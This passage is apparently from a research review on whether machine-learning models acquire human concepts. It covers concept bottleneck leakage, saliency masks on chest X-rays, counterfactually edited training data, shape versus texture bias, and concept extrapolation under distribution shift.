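A way of organising information that is efficient for one task may be inefficient for another. Huh and colleagues accept that shortcuts may work best for narrow tasks, and that a model can't represent information its inputs lack. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, for example. Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses, such as a tick that responds to heat and a bat that uses echoes. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a blog post, similarly argues that abstractions depend on the observer, contrary to Wentworth's hypothesis.

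Chan and colleagues describe a reason to expect models and people to share concepts anyway. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, and the same summary would be useful for many other goals. Models trained for many purposes should therefore share more concepts with people than specialised models do. There is much less reason to expect a classifier trained on X-rays from a few hospitals to develop a radiologist's concepts.

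### Shared objects and shared values

Wentworth's hypothesis covers the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, which he calls the inputs to human values. Agreement about what these things are does not guarantee agreement about how much they matter. For example, people who share the concept of a cow still disagree about whether to eat one.

Chan and colleagues leave open whether human values are themselves natural abstractions. If they are, quite simple ways of directing an AI system towards them might work. If only the things those values concern are natural abstractions, developers would still have to specify what matters, but could use concepts the system already has.

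Pictures seem especially unlikely to teach a model about values. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an idea a model can learn much more easily from text.

### Learned unaided or learned from people

Text contains human concepts. The Flickr user who titled a photograph "A Phone Call at Night" and tagged it "telephone" in effect supplied a concept label. The text that Fang and colleagues recovered named the correct category for 94% of the photographs. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing in which people apply their concepts and give their reasons, though people wrote most of it for purposes other than training a model. Even a collection of photographs without text reflects what people found worth photographing. Scale may therefore save developers the work of teaching concepts, but the concepts still come from people.

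Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model on recordings from unattended cameras in many places, with no text and nobody choosing the subjects, and comparing its categories with people's. If efficient organisation produces human concepts unaided, the model should develop similar categories, and adding text should do little more than name them. If the concepts come from human text, the categories should match people's much better once text is added. They should also change with the text. For example, a model trained with captions that always grouped whales with fish should learn to group them that way too.

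Existing results offer only a partial answer. In the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, matched people's odd-one-out choices more often than SigLIP, which also learned from text, even before training on human judgements. Pictures alone evidently contain much of the information needed to group everyday objects as people do. But the two models differed in more than their use of text, and people had taken the photographs. Wentworth's proposal to train models in simulated worlds with a known structure would avoid the photographers' influence.

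The answer matters most for concepts that people seldom write about, such as visual signs that a radiologist recognises but has never had to describe. If models get their concepts mainly from text, training on more text will not reliably supply these concepts, and someone will have to teach them.

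## Do taught concepts survive a change of inputs?

Teaching a model a concept means training part of it to detect that concept. Labels for "hump" don't determine how that detector will behave on new inputs, any more than labels for "camel" determine how a classifier will.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a plain concept bottleneck on bird photographs with human-labelled attributes, then tested it on copies in which they had set up to 10% of the colour values to the lowest or highest possible value. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 14.4%. When they replaced all the predicted attributes with the recorded ones, accuracy rose to 98.0%, so the errors came from detecting the attributes and not from working out the species. Training on labelled concepts didn't make the model robust to this noise, but the result doesn't show that concepts make a model more fragile, because the same noise presumably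 hurts ordinary classifiers too.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

A detector can also be right about its concept in every photograph and still pass on unrelated information about the answer, which is leakage. Suppose a model has to tell equal numbers of camels, cows and horses apart using only the concept "hump". A yes or no separates the camels from the rest, so the best possible classifier is right 67% of the time. But the concept layer passes on a score between 0 and 1, and the scores might look like this:

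| Photograph | Score for "hump" | Rounded | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel in a desert | 0.97 | Yes | Camel |
| Horse in a stable | 0.10 | No | Horse |
| Cow in a field | 0.02 | No | Cow |
| Horse in a field (new) | 0.02 | No | Cow |

If the first three rows are typical of the training photographs, the final step can learn to answer "camel" when the hump score is above 0.5, "cow" when it is below 0.05 and "horse" in between. Both the final step and the hump detector are then 100% accurate in training. The true concept provides about 0.9 bits of information about the animal and the score provides about 1.6, so about 0.7 bits have leaked. The leaked information here is about the surroundings, so the model fails when a horse stands in a field. A person's correction can also produce a wrong answer. If someone sets the score to 0 to confirm that the horse in the stable has no hump,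 the answer changes to "cow".

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2021 studies that demonstrated such problems. Margeloiu and colleagues showed that learned concepts need not match their intended meanings. Mahinpei and colleagues showed how the concept layer encodes information about the class beyond the named concepts, and how the final step comes to rely on that information.

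Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the cause is the training objective itself. Training rewards each unit z for containing all the information about its concept c, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input x and still meet the objective. A true bottleneck would also require

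I(z; x | c) = 0

which means that once you know the concept, the unit's value tells you nothing more about the input. The hump scores violate this, because they still distinguish horses from cows after you know that neither has a hump.

As a remedy, Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty on the distance between each unit and a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores of 0.10 and 0.02 are about −2.2 and −3.9 before conversion to the scale from 0 to 1. The penalty pulls both towards −3, so the final step can no longer distinguish the horse from the cow. Havasi and colleagues introduced a cruder method in 2022, which rounds each concept to yes or no before predicting the answer.

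Closing the leak would lower the example model's accuracy back to 67%, and in most real tasks too, the listed concepts don't fully determine the answer. It also wouldn't fix a bad detector. If humps and sand always occur together in training, a unit that outputs +3 for sand and −3 for anything else meets both requirements perfectly but will still miss a camel on grass.

### When a side channel misleads

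Because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, many newer designs deliberately let through information beyond the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested several of these designs on animal photographs, using only 9 of the 85 available attributes. The plain bottleneck was 76.3% accurate, while CEM, which represents each concept by several numbers instead of one, reached 90.1%.

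The extra information can become harmful when the inputs change, which the researchers call leakage poisoning. For each concept, CEM computes two lists of numbers from the photograph, one for "present" and one for "absent". A person's correction determines which list the model uses, but both lists depend on the photograph. If the photograph is noisy, the final step receives unfamiliar numbers even after the person has corrected every concept.

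Suppose a simplified model answers "camel" when 2h + s is above zero and "cow" otherwise, where h is +1 for a hump and −1 for none, and s is a side channel that stays between −1 and 1 in training. On a noisy photograph of a camel, s drops to −3. Even if a person corrects h to +1, the total is −1 and the model answers "cow". A plain bottleneck has no s, so the same correction gives a total of 2 and the answer "camel".

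The table shows accuracy on noisy bird photographs as the researchers corrected more of the concepts. The two lower rows are versions of one design, which adds a concept layer to a network that has already been through training:

| Model | No corrections | 20% corrected | 80% corrected | All corrected | All corrected, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 14.4% | 38.3% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
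| Added concept layer | 3.8% | 15.5% | 74.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Added concept layer with side channel | 4.3% | 9.8% | 40.6% | 50.3% | 88.1% |

The side channel improved accuracy on clean photographs by almost five points but lowered it on noisy ones by more than 33. The plain bottleneck's design guarantees its full recovery. Each correction replaces a number with a constant, so once a person has corrected every number, the final step receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy.

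MixCEM, the researchers' own design, tries to keep the side channel only while it is reliable. It gives each concept a fixed list of numbers c̄, which is the same for every photograph, and adds a part r(x) that depends on the photograph:

c = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier on r(x) is 0.92 when p is 0.99, 0.53 when p is 0.9, and zero when p is 0.5. During training, MixCEM must also predict the answer from the fixed lists and the true concept labels alone, which puts as much useful information as possible into those lists. After training, a further step adjusts the probabilities to reflect the model's real uncertainty more closely.

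In the camel example, suppose the model gives the hump a probability of 0.6 on the noisy photograph. The multiplier is then 0.03, the side channel contributes only −0.09, and the corrected total is 1.91, so the answer is "camel". If the model had been 99% sure, the total would have been −0.76 and the answer still wrong. MixCEM depends on models being less certain about unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they were less certain about noisy bird photographs, but this is less likely when a model has learned a shortcut. For example, a detector that relies on sand may be very confident about a cow on a beach.

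Using 9 of the 85 animal attributes, with all 9 corrected, MixCEM was 98.0% accurate on clean photographs and 83.7% on noisy ones. On test photographs shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM beat CEM by up to about 20 points after full correction. The researchers also trained models to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a threshold, then tested them on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all the labelled digits corrected, MixCEM scored about 31 points above CEM on a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, but only about 3 points above another existing design.

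These gains depend mostly on someone making the corrections. Without corrections, MixCEM's accuracy on the noisy animal photographs was about 17%, the same as CEM's. It did somewhat better than CEM under milder noise, scoring 29.7% to 24.1% on birds with 5% of the values altered and an incomplete set of concepts.

### Concept layers built after training

To avoid labelling every training photograph, developers often fit a small concept layer to the representation of an already trained network, which they leave unchanged. The layer learns the concepts from a separate set of labelled images or from another model's automatic labels, so its inputs or labels may change before anyone uses the model.

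In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy on the final task is a poor measure of whether such a layer detects its concepts. They replaced the concepts with random mixtures of the numbers in the network's representation. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, concepts from the usual sources performed only slightly better than the same number of random mixtures.

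This is because the final step can undo the mixing. If a representation contains just two independent quantities, a and b, anyone who knows a + 2b and 3a − b can work out both and then classify as well as the original network. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear classifiers when there are at least as many random mixtures as independent quantities.

They tested what the concept layers had learned on artificial pictures of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, so the true concepts were known. They measured accuracy once with a final step trained for each concept layer, and once with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to the answer. Guessing scores about 3%.

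| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's pictures | Answer accuracy, trained final step | Answer accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector, Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

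The third row is the most relevant to distribution shift. The layer learned concepts such as "striped" from abstract patterns and was 98% accurate on those but only 77% accurate on the objects, even though the labels were correct and the concepts meant the same thing in both cases. The trained final step completely hid this drop because it had learned to get the answer from whatever the concept layer passed on.

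Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out. But the concept layer can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as a model labelling every picture of water "boat". The result for Grounding DINO may be unusually bad because it was trained on natural photographs, and these pictures were geometric shapes on white backgrounds.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new pictures. A developer trains a simple classifier to tell the pictures used to teach the concepts from those in the actual task. If ε is its error rate, the difference between the two sets is approximately

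d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. Across pairs of their picture sets, this figure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the errors the concept layers made after the change. The method assumes that only the pictures change and that the concept keeps its meaning.

### Damaged photographs

Zhang and colleagues carried out a broader test, with ten kinds of damage at five levels, including blur, fog, noise and missing pixels. They trained three bottleneck models on clean photographs and changed nothing afterwards. All three used the representation of the same CLIP model, but their concepts for the bird photographs came from different places:

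- One used 1,024 typical image crops, found by grouping pieces of the training photographs, with no human labels for the concepts.
- Another used 329 phrases, from a list that began with a language model's suggestions, and scored them with CLIP.
- The third used the 112 attributes from the original bottleneck experiments. For each one, the researchers found the boundary in CLIP's representation that best separated photographs with the attribute from those without it.

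Only the third therefore drew on human concept labels, and even there the labels had no influence on the representation itself. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same representation. The figures are averages over the ten kinds of damage:

| | Image crops | Language model's phrases | Labelled attributes | Linear classifier, no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
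| Accuracy, clean photographs | 75.8% | 75.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, middle level of damage | 35.1% | 39.7% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy, worst level of damage | 16% | 23% | 29% | – |
| Photographs whose leading concept changed, worst level | 100% | 94% | 89% | – |

At the middle level, the linear classifier lost 22 points. The model with labelled attributes lost 27, and the other two lost 35 and 41. CLIP's representation had evidently already lost some useful information, and passing it through concepts increased the drop in every case. The model with labelled attributes lost the least of the three concept models, but the models also differ in how many concepts they use and how they compute them, so the human labels may not be the reason.

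Much of the extra fragility comes from the small differences between concept scores. In one example, missing pixels in a photograph of a cockatoo lowered the score of the leading concept, an image crop, from 0.00066 to 0.00058. That concept's scores normally vary by only about 0.00003, and the final step receives scores in units of that variation. The concept therefore fell from 4.4 units above average to 1.6, and the model answered "American egret". A monitor that checked only the overall size of the concept scores would not have detected the change.

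A change in the leading concept often doesn't make the model's answer wrong. Under the mildest motion blur, the leading concept of the model based on image crops changed in 83% of the bird photographs, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 63%. The answer depends on many concepts, so a few can change rank without affecting it. The changes matter more to someone who reads the leading concepts as an explanation, because nothing shows that the blur has altered them.

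Some concepts were much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each concept's score moved when they damaged the training photographs, dropped the concepts that moved most, and retrained the final step on clean photographs:

| | Image crops | Language model's phrases | Labelled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts kept | 256 of 1,024 | 206 of 329 | 84 of 112 |
| Change in accuracy, middle level of damage (points) | +9.5 | +3.2 | +1.8 |
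| Change in accuracy, clean photographs (points) | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. For the labelled attributes, the gain barely exceeded the loss on clean photographs, and all three models remained well below the linear classifier. The stable image crops showed large, sharp, whole objects, while the unstable ones were thin, blurry slivers, so part of the gain came from removing poor crops. The method also requires developers to anticipate the damage, though leaving out one kind of damage when choosing the concepts gave comparable results.

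### A test for human-labelled concepts

The noise test by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues and the earlier test with swapped backgrounds both used models trained on human concept labels, but every photograph of a species had the same labels, so a model could predict them from the species alone. A decisive test would need people to label the concepts in individual photographs, including the changed ones, because fog may hide a wing that is visible in the original.

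Researchers could then train two networks of the same design on the same photographs, one with only species labels and the other with both species and concept labels. They would use the same concept labels to fit concept detectors to the first network's finished representation. Both networks would have detectors for the same concepts, and the only difference would be whether the concept labels had shaped the representation.

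The test photographs should cover several kinds of change, such as swapped backgrounds, noise and blur, and include species that were absent from training but share attributes with familiar ones. Unfamiliar species help researchers tell whether a network recognises black wings or only infers them from the species. For each concept, the researchers should average the accuracy on photographs where it is present with the accuracy where it is absent, so that a detector can't score well by always predicting that the concept is absent. They should also predict the species with a fixed rule based on the true concepts, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did, so that a trained final step can't hide the detectors' mistakes.

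If the detectors in the network trained on concepts lose clearly less accuracy on unfamiliar photographs than those fitted afterwards, teaching the concepts has made the detectors more robust. If both lose about the same, people have learned from the labels which of the network's features to call "black wing", but the labels have not made those features more reliable.

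## Does the human content do the work?

Teaching a model human concepts or reasons also changes how much data it trains on, how varied the data are and how tightly training constrains it. Any of these changes can improve accuracy, so a taught model's better results on unfamiliar inputs may not come from the concepts or reasons themselves.

Suppose people outline the animal in 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and a model trained with their outlines does ten points better on swapped backgrounds. Further training runs could help explain the gain:

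| Change to the training | What it would mean if this worked as well |
|---|---|
| Give each photograph the outline from another one | A constraint of this kind helps wherever the outlines fall |
| Spend the same effort on labelling more photographs | The outlines are no better value than ordinary labels |
| Use outlines drawn by software | The outlines may matter, but people need not draw them |

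The first control is imperfect, because photographers tend to centre the animal and a misplaced outline will still cover part of it. The control works better for text. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the words their model should attend to, the model did worse than with no explanations, so the content mattered in that case.

### Masks on X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) gave networks masks marking the relevant part of each picture. They measured accuracy after a distribution shift and how well the networks' attribution maps matched the masks. If masks help by correcting which parts of a picture a network relies on, both measures should improve together.

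They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues discourages reliance on anything outside the mask.
- GradMask is a similar penalty, applied to the difference between the scores for the two possible answers.
- ActDiff makes a copy of each picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's representations of the copy and the original. If a patient's shoulder affects the representation, shuffling it changes the representation and the penalty grows.
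- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the copies from the originals by their representations, while the first network learns to make this impossible.
- The simplest method trains on the shuffled copies alone and then tests on whole pictures.

In the first task, which was artificial, the network had to classify pictures by whether they contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test pictures reversed this. The ordinary network relied on the box and misclassified the test pictures. All five methods reduced this reliance, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best scores. Networks whose maps matched the crosses better also tended to be more accurate.

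The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and one of two collections supplied 90% of the sick patients in training. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from the same side, front or back. The test data reversed both patterns. The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the mask and an equal-sized set of the most influential pixels, divided by the number in either.

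| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Several methods improved accuracy, but the improvement did not correspond to how much their maps overlapped with the masks. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC even though its maps matched the masks slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps matched the masks best, but its predictions were no better than guessing. The original gradient penalty helped on neither task.

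The masks helped little when there was no shortcut to correct. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between disease and collection or viewing side, ordinary training scored 0.93 and 0.76, respectively. No method beat either score by more than 0.01, and ActDiff scored only 0.63 and 0.60.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from expert knowledge. For the enlarged hearts, the "mask" was just a circle that hid the edges of the picture, where the researchers had noticed differences between the two collections. The pneumonia masks did mark the signs of disease, but the researchers didn't test misplaced masks for comparison. Shuffling everything outside a misplaced mask would also destroy most of the picture's layout, which the network probably used to recognise the viewing side. The researchers also tuned every method on pictures with the reversed pattern, which a developer would rarely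 have.

Defenders of explanation feedback can reply that attribution maps measure a model's reasons poorly, so a weak link between maps and accuracy is weak evidence about the link between reasons and accuracy. The crosses give this some support. The network trained only on shuffled copies had never seen an intact box and classified the test pictures well, yet its map still highlighted the box. However, the X-ray results were similar for three kinds of map, including one made by blanking out parts of the picture and recording how much the output changes. The reply also undermines methods that train on the maps, since penalizing a map won't correct a model's reasons well if the map measures them poorly. ActDiff doesn't use maps, which may be why it did better than the gradient penalties on pneumonia.

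### Consistent explanations without human ones

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023), Li, Qiao and colleagues improved accuracy by training on explanations that no person had supplied or checked. Their main test was Terra Incognita, a collection of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. A network is trained on photographs from three locations and has to recognise the animals at the fourth.

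During training, the method takes two pictures of the same kind of animal from different locations, x and x′, and blends them in a random proportion τ. It then compares the attribution map g of the blended picture with a blend of the two separate maps:

penalty = D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)]

where D measures the difference. The aim is for the network to rely on features that the locations share, such as the animal, and not on one location's branches. A map that gave every pixel equal influence would also satisfy the penalty, so a second penalty keeps the maps sparse.

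Average accuracy at unfamiliar locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%, but the gain ranged from 0.2 points at one location to 14.3 at another. On VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. The researchers followed the set-up of an earlier study and took the figures for ordinary training from it, so some of the difference may be due to other details of the training.

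The choice of penalty on explanations mattered. In one of the VLCS tests, ordinary training scored 74.6%. Encouraging only sparse maps lowered this to 71.2%, encouraging only consistent maps raised it to 78.1%, and encouraging both raised it to 80.2%. On Terra Incognita, an established method that blends pictures without comparing their maps scored 47.9%, so blending alone accounts for little of the gain.

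This shows that explanations can improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs without containing any human reasons. Li, Qiao and colleagues did not train a network on masks drawn by people, so human reasons could still add to the improvement. The method also requires knowing where each picture was taken. Recording this takes no extra work with a fixed camera, but the network uses it to learn which differences to ignore, much as it would if a person marked the background.

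### Edits that change the answer

A person can also change an example instead of marking what matters in it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, changing no more than necessary. One editor turned a complaint about a scene in a sports film into praise by changing "worst" to "wildest" and raising the rating from 3 stars to 8.

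These edits break spurious correlations without anyone having to identify them. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Since neither word expresses an opinion, editors left both unchanged, and each then appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews.

The researchers compared 1,707 original reviews plus their edited versions with the same total number of unedited reviews. They trained five kinds of model on each set and tested them on three other kinds of text. The edited set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, the figures were:

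| Test | Unedited reviews only | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The two training sets were the same size, but the one with edited reviews took more work to make. Each edit took about five minutes, or around 140 hours for the set, while thousands more labelled reviews were already available. The researchers also trained models on 19,000 unedited reviews, but didn't report how those models performed on the other kinds of text.

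A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the editors had picked out the words that matter. The researchers replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words with random ones, then trained models on the damaged reviews. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for BERT and for a simpler classifier that only counts words:

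| Words replaced in training | Word counts, film reviews | Word counts, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the editors changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All the others | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Damaging the words the editors chose hurt performance about as much as damaging the other words on film reviews, but far more on Yelp. The other words evidently included many clues that worked only for films. This pattern did not appear when the researchers selected words by attention or gradients instead, which is some of the best evidence that people's choices contain information that a model's own attribution maps lack. Even so, when two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

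The results were much weaker for natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Stacey and colleagues used. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 8,300 sentence pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and edited versions of them. This model did no better on pairs from other sources than one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, though both beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Edited pairs repeat most of the original wording, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct two- to four-word phrases as the unedited set. Since writing a new pair takes about as long as editing an old one, the researchers saw "no obvious value" in paying for such edits as training data.

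Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of a picture in which two children eat pizza, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. The word "two" is the same in both versions, so this pair doesn't teach a model to use numbers, and the model may then miss the error in "three children". If nobody edits a feature that matters, the model can't tell it from a spurious one using these pairs. If people turned cows into camels only by adding humps, a model could learn to ignore the animal's legs and face along with the grass.

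They tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs at a time, with only one kind of edit in each set:

| Training pairs | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edited by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edited by replacing a few words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each kind of edit in the table improved results on its matching test and worsened them on the other two. A broader kind, which replaced whole phrases, did slightly better than unedited pairs on inserted and replaced words, but slightly worse on negation and on its own matching test. Mixing more kinds of edit, with the total number of pairs unchanged, improved accuracy on sentences from other sources. But when edits were collected in the usual way, edited pairs beat unedited ones only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 pairs,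 perhaps because editors kept making the same kinds of change.

The editors also added their habits to the training data along with their knowledge, and one habit strengthened a shortcut. They often created a contradiction by adding "not" or "no", which made those words an even better clue to the "contradiction" label. On sentence pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited pairs and 63.3% after training on unedited ones. Huang and colleagues had found a similar loss.

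Film reviews may have benefited more because they are long and each edit changes words in several places. Opinion words such as "awful" also mean much the same in a restaurant review. Whether one sentence implies another can depend on a verb, a number, a negation or many other things, but an editor usually changes only one of them.

The strength of the original model matters too. In a comparison by Joshi and He, training on edited pairs changed BERT's accuracy on other sources from 59.7% to 60.2% (within the margin of error) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text and may already have learned what the edited pairs could add.

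### Edits written by machines

Machine-written edits could save developers the cost of human editors, but they worked less well than human edits in a 2020 study by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues. The researchers used four automatic systems to reverse the opinion in film reviews. When tested on Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% after training on human edits, 80.0% with unedited reviews alone, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the automatic edits. Some automatic edits helped on Twitter posts, though less than human ones.

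Language models soon narrowed the gap between automatic and human edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a model make larger and more natural changes instead of the smallest possible ones. Training on these edits improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. This fits Joshi and He's argument that small, repetitive edits are a weakness. *iFlip* (2026) improves automatic edits over several rounds of feedback, and its edits changed the answer more often than those of competing methods. But an edit that reliably changes the answer can still teach a shortcut, as the editors who added "not" showed.

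Recent comparisons also suggest that the content matters more than who supplies it. In the 2025 tests by Enouen and Galhotra, a language model chose which concepts to remove at least as well as people did. In the 2026 experiments on model specs, machine-written documents worked better when they connected a preference to a value.

These comparisons can't separate human knowledge from machine knowledge, because the language models were trained on human writing. They do weaken the case for collecting new annotations where a model already has the relevant concept.

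### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, but networks trained on ImageNet rely much more on texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues demonstrated this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant".

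They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in other visual styles, so that texture no longer indicated which object was shown. A network trained on these pictures relied more on shape and was also more accurate on images with noise and other damage. Many researchers concluded that relying more on shape had caused the improvement. If so, this would be a clear case of a human-like way of seeing making a model more robust.

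But the repainted pictures were also more varied than ordinary ones. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by training networks on outline drawings extracted from photographs. Outlines keep the shapes and remove the texture, but don't add a variety of styles. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% on undamaged ones. The table shows how many of 100 conflicting pictures each network classified by shape, and its average accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of damage:

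| Added training pictures | Classified by shape | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Outlines | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted outlines | 55 | 71.8% |
| Outlines, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Repainted outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training with outlines alone made the network rely on shape four times as often but made it slightly less accurate on damaged photographs. The most robust network relied on shape less than any other except the ordinary one. Variety of style explains these results much better than reliance on shape, which Mummadi and colleagues call a byproduct.

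They also found that an ordinary network had already learned most of the features it needed to recognize blurred pictures, but gave them little weight. When they used blurred pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale its features, its accuracy on such pictures rose from 43% to 77%. Similarly, the vision models needed only a simple adapter to match people's judgments of similarity.

Blur and noise obscure outlines as well as textures, so shape should help less with damaged photographs than with pictures whose texture has changed completely, such as sketches. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) included such pictures in a comparison of 48 networks that had the same design but different training. On a scale from 0 (always going by texture) to 1 (always going by shape), people score 0.96, the standard network 0.21 and one trained on repainted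 photographs 0.81.

Networks that relied more on shape tended to be better at recognizing sketches, paintings and similar pictures, but the correlation was only moderate. It excludes networks trained to resist deliberate attacks, which did best when they relied on shape and texture about equally. On ordinary photographs, the networks that relied most on shape were the least accurate. Across all the tests together, reliance on shape was a poor predictor of performance.

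One trait that people lack was a better predictor. Some networks can recognise a few pictures after a filter has removed everything but the finest detail, leaving what looks like noise to a person. These networks tended to do better on every kind of test except deliberate attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these are only correlations, and that reliance on shape might still help in combination with other traits.

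## What does a human concept mean in a case no one has labelled?

A cow on a beach can be hard for a model to classify, but people agree that it is a cow. Other new cases are hard for people too. When aeroplanes were introduced, for example, it was unclear how far upwards land ownership extended. If human concepts are undefined in sufficiently new situations, copying them can't determine what a model should do in those situations.

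### How concepts come apart

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together. One example in Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, is a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia was a communist state that included Croatia, these loyalties were compatible. When the country broke up, the person had to choose between them, and their earlier preferences, however strong, didn't determine which to keep.

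A classifier's concept of a cow can splinter in the same way. If shape and background always match in the training photographs, the classifier can fit the labels by relying on shape, background or any mix of the two. These rules give different answers when a cow appears on sand.

Armstrong's proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define as extending a concept or learned feature beyond its original context. It involves three steps:

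1. Form several readings of the concept that all fit the labelled data.
2. Find new, unlabelled cases in which the readings disagree.
3. Choose one reading, ask a person, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

Some concepts have one reasonable reading in a new case, while others have several or none. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that mass had only one real successor when physicists adopted relativity. Temperature had at least two, the physicist's quantity and how hot or cold something feels. The ancient Greek concept of air as an element has no real successor. Moral concepts can also be extended, as when people went from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

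New unlabelled data help show which interpretations of a label are worth considering. Suppose a model learns to classify pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also distinguish the two classes. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful interpretations are that the label depends on the top digit or on the bottom digit. If the pictures instead combine the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, the useful interpretations are that it depends on the left half or on the right half.

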